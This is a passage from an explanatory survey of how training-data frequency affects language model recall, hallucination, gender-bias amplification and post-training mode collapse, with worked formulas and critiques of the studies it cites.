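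People given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about obscure things aren't simply harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents they had counted for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell substantially on the questions with many documents but only a little on those with few, most of which the first model had already got wrong. This is good evidence that the documents caused the correct answers.

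Their counts are rough. When they read a sample of the documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier controlled experiments in which models could answer questions about a fact only if the training text had stated it in several different ways. A thousand copies of one sentence may teach a model less than the count suggests. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) also points out that a model can give the right answer at one point in training and a wrong one later.

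Models have improved a great deal since BLOOM, but the pattern is still there. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from fields with millions of publications to topics with fewer than 50. An automated system checked the title, authors, year and other details of each reference and gave it a score from 0 to 1. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion weights, the researchers fitted this formula:

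quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of weights and S is the number of publications on the topic. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are constants the researchers fitted to the data. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality. In the middle of the range, ten times as many publications raised the score by about 0.08, while ten times as many weights raised it by about 0.22 within the Llama family.

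Smith and colleagues suggest that a model has to store more facts than it has independent directions, so the facts interfere with one another. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger model has less interference. The results fit this account but would also fit others. Publication count is only a stand-in for frequency in the training data. Each model also generated its own list of references, and a large field has more famous papers to draw from, so part of the effect may come from which papers the models generated rather than from repetition.

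Li sorted the test's obscure questions into seven tiers according to which of six models, from very small to very large, could answer them. On the second-hardest tier, GPT-5.5 got 67% right. On the hardest, the best models released by mid-2026 got between 22% and 28% right, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Because Li used models to define the tiers, the results don't show how many documents must contain a fact before a model can recall it.

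Frequency seems to matter less when the answer is in the prompt. *MemoReason* (2026) tested a reasoning version of Olmo 3 with questions about 100 documents, then replaced the real names in the documents with invented ones and asked again. If familiar names helped the model read the documents, accuracy should have dropped most when the most common names were replaced. The correlation between a name's frequency in the training data and the drop in accuracy was −0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero.

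### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The right date is in autumn. Such false but plausible statements are called hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that we should expect them for one kind of fact. The proof combines two older ideas, the Good–Turing estimate and calibration.

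The Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, predicts how much of a source you have not seen yet. Suppose a tiny corpus contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Four are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and three private individuals have one each. Set aside one statement at random and look at the other nine. The one you set aside is about somebody new only if it was one of the three that occur once, and the chance of that is 30%. The chance that the next statement from the same source is about somebody new is therefore also about 30%:

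share of unseen facts ≈ (number of facts that occur exactly once) / (total number of statements)

The denominator counts statements, not people. Three of the five people in this corpus occur once, but the estimate is 30%, not 60%.

Calibration means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. For a text generator, we can group together all the statements that the model produces with roughly the same probability. The model is calibrated if each group makes up the same share of its output as it does of the source the model learned from.

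These are probabilities of statements, not of strings of words. The same birthday can be written in many ways, so *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that first group answers with the same meaning. Kalai and Vempala point out that very simple models that predict each word from the previous two are well calibrated word by word, yet mostly produce gibberish.

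If a corpus has 100 million birthday statements, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, then by the Good–Turing estimate about 20% of new statements from the same source would give birthdays that are not in the corpus. A model that only repeated birthdays it had seen would produce each of them 1.25 times as often as the source does, so it would not be calibrated. A calibrated model has to use about 20% of its birthday statements for people whose birthdays it has not seen. Nothing in the corpus shows which of the 365 possible dates is right for each of these people, so the model will be wrong in 364 cases out of 365, and about 19.9% of its birthday statements will be false.

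Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and may decline to answer. With at least 99% probability, for N statements and 364 wrong answers per question:

error rate ≥ (share that occur once) − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from calibration. In the example, the other two corrections are 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the error rate is at least 18.0% minus δ. The researchers also proved that a calibrated model can have an error rate of at most 20.1%, so the lower limit is nearly exact.

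Kalai and colleagues derived this formula by using the model as a classifier of statements it is given. The classifier accepts a date as correct if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. Half the dates in the test are true and half are random wrong ones. If a person is not in the corpus and the model spreads its probability evenly over the 365 possible dates, the classifier rejects all of them and is wrong half the time. Kalai and colleagues proved that a calibrated model's error rate is at least about twice its classifier's, so the model's error rate here is close to 100%.

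Pretraining keeps δ small because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the corpus, as in the earlier example of "he" and "she".

### What the limit leaves out

The original proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the training data has no errors, and that false statements greatly outnumber true ones. Real training data contains many errors, and a model may repeat them, so the researchers expect the actual rate of falsehoods to be higher. More importantly, the proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for a stranger's birthday but not for arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and apply it to numbers it has never seen.

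The limit also doesn't apply to facts that occur more than once. Kalai and Vempala give scholarly references as an example, because authors and indexes list almost every paper in several places. The invented references that Smith and colleagues collected and BLOOM's errors on questions with ten supporting documents must therefore have some other cause, and limited storage is a likely one.

Miao and Kearns ran the first experiments on the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They used very simple models, which predict each item in a list from the one before. They trained these models on 10,000 statements about films and varied the share of statements that occurred only once. As this share rose from zero to 100%, false statements rose from about zero to about 50% of the output. This is consistent with the formula, because the models also became less calibrated.

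The researchers then deliberately made models worse calibrated. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small model called T5 on invented biographies, about 28% of which occurred only once. Near the end of training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, and the rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%. But the result depends on the type of model. With GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, repeating examples at the end made things worse, and repeating them at the start reduced false statements by only 8–10%.

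Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, dropped the assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true. A chemist, for example, can tell that some untested formulas are more plausible than others. If each plausible candidate has a 20% to 50% chance of being true, a model that proposes such candidates will produce, on average, one to four falsehoods for every truth. The share of its output made up of unseen statements then limits both its discoveries and its errors.

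The experiments used two open-weight models, fine-tuned on the formulas of known materials and tested on materials added to the database later. The models found more of the new materials when more of the chemical systems (sets of elements) in the training data occurred only once, even when the number of different systems stayed the same. In tests on unseen materials from the original database, both correct and false new formulas became more common. The definition of "once" is looser here than in the theorem, because two different materials made of the same elements count as a repetition.

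### Declining to answer

A model that outputs "I don't know" for every birthday it has not seen makes no errors, which is consistent with the formula. In the example, 80% of the questions are about known birthdays and 20% are about unknown ones. The source gives a date for everyone, but the model outputs "I don't know" 20% of the time. This mismatch makes δ equal to 20 percentage points, which cancels the 20% of statements that occur once, so the lower limit on errors falls to zero.

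Hallucination is therefore a consequence of pretraining that post-training can change, so it is not inevitable for language models in general. OpenAI's tests showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Teaching a model to decline to answer is another way post-training can make it more truthful but less faithful to its corpus.

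Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because the standard tests reward it. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, and deducting nine points for each wrong answer. The same guess would then lose eight points on average.

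Li's test also gives no credit for declining to answer, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a model has kept fewer facts. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 73.5% of the questions correctly and Opus 4.8 only 61.9%, but Li attributes the fall mainly to more frequent refusals. Counting refusals separately from wrong answers would show more clearly which facts a model has kept.

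## Whether a model exaggerates imbalances in its data

Word vectors closely follow women's share of each job, but a correlation can't reveal whether a model makes an imbalance larger. To find that out, an auditor has to compare proportions. Bias amplification means that an imbalance is larger in a model's outputs than in its training data. If a group makes up T% of the comparable training items and G% of the outputs:

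amplification = d × (G − T)

The factor d is +1 if the group is a majority in the training items and −1 if it is a minority. A positive result therefore means the model has increased the imbalance.

Suppose women make up 25% of the engineers in a model's training images and 10% of the engineers in the images it generates. Women are the minority, so the change in their share is multiplied by −1, and the amplification is −1 × (10 − 25), or 15 percentage points. Using the men's share gives the same answer, because +1 × (90 − 75) is also 15.

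Some researchers use "amplification" to describe a gap between a model's outputs and real-world figures. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports it in four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which showed women 20 to 31 percentage points less often, on average, than US employment figures would suggest. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), the gap went the other way. Women made up 85% of the software developers invented by Google's Gemini, but they hold only 20% of those jobs in the US. Without a comparison to the training data, we can't tell how much of either gap came from the data and how much came from the model.

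### Stable Diffusion and its captions

In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with the models' training data, which came from LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. For each of 62 occupations, they took 500 random training images whose captions mentioned it and generated 500 images with each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". A program discarded images without exactly one face, and a classifier called CLIP labelled the rest as male or female. They kept only the images for which CLIP was at least 90% confident.

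The researchers measured amplification as |G − 50| − |T − 50|, which gives the same number as the signed formula above unless the majority changes. If women went from 40% of the training images to 65% of the outputs, this version would give +5 and the signed formula would give −25. They left out occupations where the majority changed.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to amplify the gender imbalance in its training data by 12.57 points on average. But 59.5% of the training captions mentioned the person's gender, while the prompts never did. Captions were also more likely to mention gender when it was unusual for the job. For example, 68% of captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics.

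Some invented counts show why this matters. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 images of mechanics, 200 of women and 800 of men, and the captions state gender at those two rates:

| Caption | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the gender | 136 | 240 | 36% |
| Does not state it | 64 | 560 | 10% |
| All captions | 200 | 800 | 20% |

The prompt "A photo of a mechanic" resembles the captions that don't state the gender. A model that had learned those captions perfectly would generate women 10% of the time. An auditor who compared this figure with the share of women in all 1,000 images would report an amplification of 10 points, although the model had not exaggerated the imbalance it learned from those captions.

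Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with training images whose captions were more like the prompts. They converted the captions and prompts into vectors and took the 500 captions closest to each prompt. This also removed some differences in meaning. For example, a "president" in a random caption might run a company or a business association, but the model mostly drew heads of state.

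| Training images used for comparison | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that do not state gender | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that do not state gender | 4.35 |

Finally, they used the training captions as prompts, and the amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure is low partly because many of the captions stated the gender, and the model followed them 98% of the time. For captions that didn't state it, the amplification was 2.05 points. Both figures are small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

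So at least two-thirds of the original 12.57 points came from comparing dissimilar texts. The researchers chose which training images to keep by their captions, without looking at who was in them, so they were not selecting images that agreed with the model. They acknowledge that the vectors they used to find similar captions may be biased.

The result doesn't help a user who asks for a mechanic and gets nine men out of ten, but it does suggest a different remedy. If the cause is a mismatch between captions and prompts, developers could rewrite the captions to resemble what users type, as Seshadri and colleagues recommend.

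### The same question for a language model

In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (November 2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues did a similar study of text, using OLMo 7B, an early model in the OLMo family, and Dolma, its public training corpus. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved 100,000 documents and looked for words such as "she" and "father" in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones.

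They then had the base model continue sentences such as "On a typical day, the mechanic…", using 23 prompts and four sampling settings. They put questions to two post-trained versions, one with instruction tuning only and the other with preference alignment as well. In all, they collected more than 3 million responses, and kept those that contained words for only one gender. The table shows women's share of the outputs minus their share in the corpus, in percentage points:

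| Sector | Base model | Instruction tuning | Preference alignment as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | −15.7 | +5.5 | +24.4 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |

Thaler and colleagues call any positive number amplification, whichever gender is in the majority. This can be confusing, because the term then includes cases where a model reverses an imbalance. In architecture and engineering, for example, women went from about 19% in the corpus to about 70% in the last model's outputs.

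Another of their measures, the average distance from an even split, is closer to the one in the image study. It was 25 points in the corpus and 35 in the base model's outputs, so the base model amplified the imbalance by about 10 points on this measure. The distance fell to 21 points after instruction tuning and rose to 25 after preference alignment. The final model was as far from an even split as the corpus, but often in the opposite direction.

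The objection raised in the image study still applies to this study. The corpus figure covers every kind of sentence that mentions an occupation, including those with phrases such as "female mechanic", which writers use when the gender is unusual. The prompts use just the word "mechanic". If the text that follows the bare word is more often about men, a model could reproduce it perfectly and still appear to amplify the imbalance. The results hardly changed with the type of prompt, but that doesn't rule out the problem, because none of the prompts stated a gender.

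The counting rules also differed between the corpus and the outputs. In the corpus, the sentence "The nurse told him to sit down" counted as linking nurses with men. In the outputs, a response counted only if it contained words for just one gender. A better comparison would use corpus passages that mention the occupation without a gender label, in sentences like the prompts, and count the pronouns that follow. Until someone does this, the 10 points are weak evidence that the base model exaggerated any imbalance.

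The reversal after post-training is too large to dismiss so easily, although the switch from unfinished sentences to questions may account for part of it. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the post-training data was more balanced. But 61% of the gendered associations in the instruction-tuning data were male, so that data can't by itself explain why a model would write mostly about women.

### Olmo 3 after each stage of post-training

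Developers have long since replaced the models in both of these studies. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak examined the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (October 2026). They asked the base model, and the model after each of three stages of post-training, to write short stories about workers in 15 occupations. The prompts gave each worker's job and education but not their gender.

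After instruction tuning, the odds of a female character (the number of women divided by the number of men) were 2.31 times the base model's. They were 2.77 times the base model's after preference alignment and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If the base model wrote about women 20% of the time, these ratios would raise the share to 37%, 41% and 44%.

The instruction-tuning data doesn't explain the increase here either. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were about men. The researchers did not measure the pretraining corpus, so their results can't show whether the base model amplified an imbalance. As in the earlier study, the base model also needed a different style of prompt, which complicates comparisons with the later versions. All the post-trained versions received the same instructions, so a difference in prompts can't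 explain the increases between the later stages.

Post-training raised the share of female characters but did not remove the differences between jobs. Compared with the odds for an artist, the odds that a character was female were 8.2 times as high for a secretary and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter.

### Stereotypes across a training run

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (November 2026), Yahia, Zhou and colleagues tracked stereotypes throughout training, using more than 780 saved checkpoints from several model families. One of their tests, CrowS-Pairs, contains 1,677 pairs of sentences that differ in a few words. In one pair, one sentence says old people can't learn new tricks and the other says young people can't. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length.

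The scores for OLMo 2 1B rose early and then barely moved:

| Checkpoint | All pairs | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.461 | 0.569 | 0.207 |
| 7% of the way through pretraining | 0.581 | 0.634 | 0.432 |
| End of pretraining | 0.597 | 0.647 | 0.432 |
| Final assistant | 0.597 | 0.656 | 0.441 |

A score of 0.5 should mean no preference, but the untrained model scored 0.207 on religion and 0.569 on gender. It gives every token roughly the same probability, so it probably favours whichever sentence has fewer tokens for its length. The religion score more than doubled during training, to 0.441, but someone who saw only the final score might conclude that the model leans against religious stereotypes.

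Small differences between checkpoints mean little, because the margin of error for a single score is about 0.023 with 1,677 pairs. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) reworded English test items without changing their meaning, and this alone typically moved the average stereotype scores of ten models by 0.008 on a related scale. Scores for individual categories are even less reliable. When Yahia and colleagues compared ten copies of another model that differed only in random seed, the scores for physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points.

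They also checked whether the preferences follow the corpus. For a pair of sentences about lazy and diligent Italians, they counted how often "Italy" appears within 40 words of "lazy" and of "diligent". They compared each count with the number expected by chance:

association(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

If "Italy" occurs near "lazy" four times as often as expected, the association is 2. If it occurs near "diligent" twice as often as expected, the association is 1. The corpus then favours the stereotype by the difference, which is 1. These differences had no clear relationship with the untrained model's preferences. From 2,000 training steps onwards, stronger associations in the corpus correlated with stronger preferences in the model, even after the researchers allowed for word frequency and sentence length.

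This is good evidence that models learn stereotypes from word patterns early in pretraining. It isn't evidence that they amplify them, because the corpus contains no proportion to compare with a preference between two sentences, and a correlation has the same limitation here as with word vectors. It also doesn't conflict with the results for Olmo 3, because post-training can make a model write about more women in every job and still leave it more likely to associate nursing than carpentry with women.

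### A medical model and a very small baseline

In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (June 2026), Soetan concludes that most of the bias in ClinicalBERT, a medical model, came from the model itself. ClinicalBERT fills in missing words and learned from patient notes at a single hospital. Soetan took 98 sentences from those notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black male", and blanked out words such as "refused" or "agitated". Soetan then compared the probability the model gave each missing word with the probability it gave when the patient was described as a White man.

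Soetan then counted how often the same words occurred in notes about patients of each race. Soetan classed a result as amplification if the model's difference and the notes' difference had opposite signs. By that rule, 21 of 32 statistically significant results (65.6%) were amplification.

"Refused" was about twice as common in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients (15.38 against 7.75 per 10,000 tokens), yet the model gave the word a lower probability for Black women than for White men. A model that exaggerated this imbalance would have given it a higher probability for Black women.

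The word counts are also very small. The published rates for Asian patients are all multiples of 4.76 per 10,000 tokens, which suggests a sample of about 2,100 tokens. "Agitated" did not occur in that sample, but even if the word were as common for Asian patients as for White patients, a sample that size would contain no occurrences about 40% of the time. The rates for Black patients fit a sample of about 13,000 tokens with six occurrences of "agitated". That is 4.62 per 10,000, compared with 4.38 for White patients. With five occurrences instead of six, the rate would be 3.85, and the model's lower probability for Black patients would agree with the notes instead of contradicting them.

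The audit also reports 32 significant findings in total, but its tables list only 17. The findings suggest that ClinicalBERT responds to descriptions of race and gender, but they do not adequately support the conclusion that rebalancing the data would probably not be enough.

### Deciding who is in the text or picture

The rule for deciding which corpus items count as comparable can change a result by a factor of three, as the image study shows. An auditor should fix this rule before looking at the outputs, and ideally report the result under more than one rule.

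The auditor also has to infer each person's gender, and mistakes can make a model appear to amplify an imbalance when it doesn't. Suppose women make up 10% of the people in both the training photographs and the outputs. A classifier that mislabels 10% of the men and 10% of the women in the photographs will label 18% of the people in them as women, because the mislabelled men outnumber the mislabelled women. If generated faces are clearer and the error rate for them is only 2%, it will label 11.6% of the people in the outputs as women. The auditor will then find an amplification of more than 6 points, all of it due to classifier errors.

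Counting pronouns doesn't always identify gender in text. When Gadhia and colleagues specified the gender in their prompts, 15.9% of the stories were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns, so they used a classifier instead. Its label matched the specified gender in 90.5% of those stories, while 5.5% received the other gender and 4% received neither. All these gender studies sort people into two groups, so they can't measure how models represent anyone else.

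Ethnicity is harder to check because English pronouns don't indicate it. Soetan took patients' race from hospital records, but ClinicalBERT learned from the notes, so it could connect a word with a patient's race only if the notes gave some clue to it. The test sentences always stated the race, which creates a mismatch similar to the one between captions and prompts.

Prompts need as much care as the corpus because their wording can change the result. Stable Diffusion drew mostly men for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "A photo of an attorney at work". Even after the researchers matched the captions, the average amplification was 1.11 points for the prompt that asked for a photo of a face and 8.72 points for the one that asked for a portrait. An audit with only one of these prompts could have found either slight amplification or much more.

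### How temperature enlarges a majority

Language models have one more source of apparent amplification, the sampling temperature, which turned a learned share of 30% into 20% in an earlier example. If one token decides between two options with probabilities p and q, the odds at temperature T are:

odds = (p / q)^(1/T)

At a temperature of 0.5, this squares the odds. For a share of 30%, they fall from 3/7 to 9/49, which lowers the share to 15.5% and looks like an amplification of 14.5 points. The table applies the formula to other cases:

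| Women's share at temperature 1 | At 0.7 | At 0.5 | At 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 43% | 40% | 27% |
| 30% | 23% | 16% | 1% |
| 10% | 4% | 1% | Almost 0 |

Always picking the likeliest token would remove the minority completely, even if its share was 45%.

In a whole story, many words can influence a character's gender, so the effect of sampling settings is harder to predict. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-7B, write stories about people in 60 occupations. The main character was a woman in 78.6% of the stories at temperature 1 and in 81.7% when the model always picked the most likely token. Thaler and colleagues also found that sampling settings made very little difference overall.

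But averages over many occupations can hide the effect. If a model gives women a 90% share in one job and 10% in another, always picking the more likely option changes these to 100% and 0%, but the average stays at 50%. An auditor should therefore check each occupation separately and sample at temperature 1, with any settings that remove unlikely words turned off. An auditor with access to token probabilities can compare them directly instead of sampling.

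Temperature 1 isn't enough to prevent exaggeration in diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. One such model, LLaDA, by default draws a word for every blank and keeps those with the highest probabilities. If "she" is less likely than "he" in some position, LLaDA is less likely to keep a "she" it has drawn than a "he". Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the more likely option by about 2.3, which would reduce the other option's share from 40% to 22%.

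The order in which the words are written also affects the character's gender. The program fills in the blanks it is most confident about first, and for jobs where the model didn't strongly favour either gender, these early words tended to make a male character more likely. Before LLaDA had written anything, it gave the manager in a story a 66% chance of being a woman, but with the default program and a temperature of 0.5, only 21% of the stories had a female manager. The shift towards men disappeared when the researchers had the program choose the character's gender first, using the model's probabilities.

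## How post-training narrows the outputs

An operator can undo the effect of temperature by changing a setting, but post-training changes the model's weights. A post-trained model may give much the same response every time, even at temperature 1. Researchers call this mode collapse because the outputs concentrate around a few modes, or peaks, of the distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which models asked to choose evenly between options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. For some questions, the odds in favour of that option were over a million to one. Raising the temperature to 2 would only reduce such odds to about 1,100 to one.

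### From matching the data to scoring well

In pretraining, a model reaches its lowest loss by matching the proportions in its training data. Instruction tuning keeps that goal but replaces the corpus with a collection of example responses. The goal of reinforcement learning is instead to maximize a score, called the reward. The model writes complete responses, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward may come from an automatic check of the answer or from a second model that predicts which responses people prefer. If one kind of story scores slightly higher than the rest, a model earns the highest average reward by writing only that kind.

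Developers usually restrain this with a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, such as the base model. The standard objective is to maximise:

average reward − β × KL(model ‖ base)

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, divide the model's probability for a response by the base model's, take the logarithm, and average over the model's responses. It is zero when the two models agree. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the exact solution:

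π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the base model's probability for response y, r(y) is the reward, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a base model asked for a story writes about a war, a family or a lighthouse, and the three kinds of story earn slightly different rewards:

| Story | Reward | Base model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
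| War | 0.7 | 50% | 47% | 21% | 6% | Almost 0 |
| Family | 0.8 | 40% | 42% | 47% | 33% | 0.02% |
| Lighthouse | 0.9 | 10% | 11% | 32% | 61% | 99.98% |

With a weak penalty, the lighthouse dominates the outputs, although it was the rarest subject and scores only 0.1 more than the next-highest. At β = 0.01, each extra 0.1 of reward multiplies the odds by about 22,000. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that a model can lose its variety because training worked, since the distribution that maximizes the objective is itself narrow.

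*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because any response that was possible before training remains possible afterwards. Such a response can still become very unlikely, like the war story in the last column, which has a probability of about one in 100 million. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not remove.

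*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the direction of the KL term. As written above, the term averages over the new model's responses, so the penalty for dropping a kind of story altogether is fairly small. Averaging over the responses that training ought to preserve would make that penalty large. But GX-Chen and colleagues found that reversing the KL term does not guarantee variety, and that the penalty's strength and the sizes of the rewards matter more.

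The formula does not necessarily narrow the outputs. A developer could use the same objective to move the model towards the corpus's proportions by giving higher rewards to outputs that the model produces less often than they appear in the corpus. Rewards for quality or correctness are not designed to do this.

### Elias in the lighthouse

The clearest example of sameness comes from *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026). Hamilton and Mimno gave four models five very short requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-weight reasoning version of Olmo 3. Another model then listed the characters' names and professions and the settings in the 20,000 stories, and a statistical procedure picked out the most common words.

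At least one of just 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. The others were the names Mara and Elara and six professions, including clockmaker and librarian. Claude gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". "Lighthouse" appears in 0.09% of 272,600 stories that people wrote for an online forum.

The models' stories are more alike in their settings than in their characters' names. "Elias" made up 10,752 of every million words in Gemini's stories but 9 in Claude's. GPT's stories tended to use "Mara", and Olmo's tended to use "Elara".

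Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the source. They compared the stories with 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021 and with the data behind Olmo 3. The table gives occurrences per million words:

| Word | All four models | Olmo 3 alone | Its post-training stories | Its web fiction | Published novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 893 | 52.7 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 6,626 | 108 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
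| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 1,959 | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.5 |

"Elias" was about 900 times as common in the generated stories as in the novels. The fairest comparison is between the stories Olmo 3 generated and the stories in its post-training data. "Elias" was 17 times as common in the generated stories, "Elara" 61 times and "lighthouse" 194 times. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data contain any of the 11 words.

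This rules out the simplest explanation, that the models reproduce how often these words occur in published novels or, in Olmo 3's case, in its training data, but the outputs could still match some smaller part of the data. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction, for which a user had probably named the characters. A request that says only "Write a story" may resemble a few hundred training examples, and the study does not report what share of those include a lighthouse. The same problem arose when researchers compared Stable Diffusion's images with captions unlike the prompts used to generate them. Hamilton and Mimno do mention similar behaviour with more complex requests, which weakens the objection.

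Much of the fiction in the post-training data contains copyrighted characters or adult material, which Olmo 3 rarely produces. The paper's conjecture is that alignment teaches models to avoid both, leaving a small stock of harmless stories to imitate. The 11 words do become more common in the data for later stages, rising from 3.0% of stories in instruction tuning to 8.0% in preference alignment and 10.9% in reinforcement learning. But nobody has retrained the model without the 3,053 stories to see whether Elias disappears. Even the claim that the three closed models trained on similar data is an inference.

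### Counting collisions

A list of favourite words has to be made anew for each model and language. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use a more general measure, the collision probability. This is the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical. If the possible responses have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

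C = p₁² + p₂² + …

The collision gap is the model's collision probability minus that of a target, such as a group of people. A positive gap means that the model repeats itself too much, and a negative one that it is too varied. Here are some invented figures for the name of a character:

| | Tom | Ann | Elias | Collision probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.38 | – |
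| Model A | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.665 | 0.285 |
| Model B | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.38 | 0 |

One divided by the collision probability is the number of equally common names that would give the same probability. This number is 2.6 for the writers and 1.5 for model A. Model B has no gap, but the names it produces most often are the wrong ones. A gap of zero shows that a model's names are as varied as they should be, but not that each name appears in the right proportion. Whole stories or programs almost never match exactly, so the researchers score how similar they are from 0 to 1 instead of checking whether they are identical.

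*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) applied the measure to characters' names in 44,782 stories by 20 models. On average, two characters from the same model's ordinary stories shared a name 7.3% of the time, as would happen if the model used about 14 names equally often. Popular taste doesn't fully explain this repetition, since 16.6% of the characters in the French stories were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of births in the French register.

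Forbidding each model's 20 most-used names mostly led it to repeat other names instead. One model started using Hemlock, and the share of names found in the English-language register fell from 52% to 20%. Another method worked much better. The model wrote the story with blanks for the names, proposed five sets of names, and gave a probability for each, and a program then chose a set at random according to those probabilities. This alone reduced collisions by 89%, and also avoiding names that had already become common brought them down to 0.4%. The models could evidently produce many more names than they normally used, so an auditor should not assume that something missing from ordinary outputs is missing from the weights.

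Skobelev and colleagues tried to restore variety by fine-tuning four small post-trained models on people's answers to three large surveys. Three of the models started with 1.6 to 2.9 times the human collision probability, so their answers varied too little. After about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of the human level for every model on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer examples made the fourth model, which had started close to the human level, much worse.

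They repeated the experiment with people's solutions to programming problems, scoring how similar the programs were in structure. Before fine-tuning, two models were less varied than the human programmers and two were more varied. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level. They also proved that the gap in variety between target and model can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between them, so a model that fits the target closely enough must have about the right variety. This makes fine-tuning a promising remedy where plenty of human examples exist, but the experiments did not include fiction.

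### Why outputs become alike

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the problem to the people who compare responses for preference training, who systematically favoured familiar text in several sets of comparisons. Suppose all responses are equally good, but the reward includes a bonus of α times the logarithm of the base model's probability. Under the formula for the best probabilities, training then raises each base probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results. If α equals β, this squares the odds, just as a temperature of 0.5 does. Collecting more ratings would not help, because the raters really do prefer the typical response.

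This account explains well why common choices become more common. It is less convincing for the name Elara, which is so rare in Olmo 3's web data that the base model presumably gives it a low probability.

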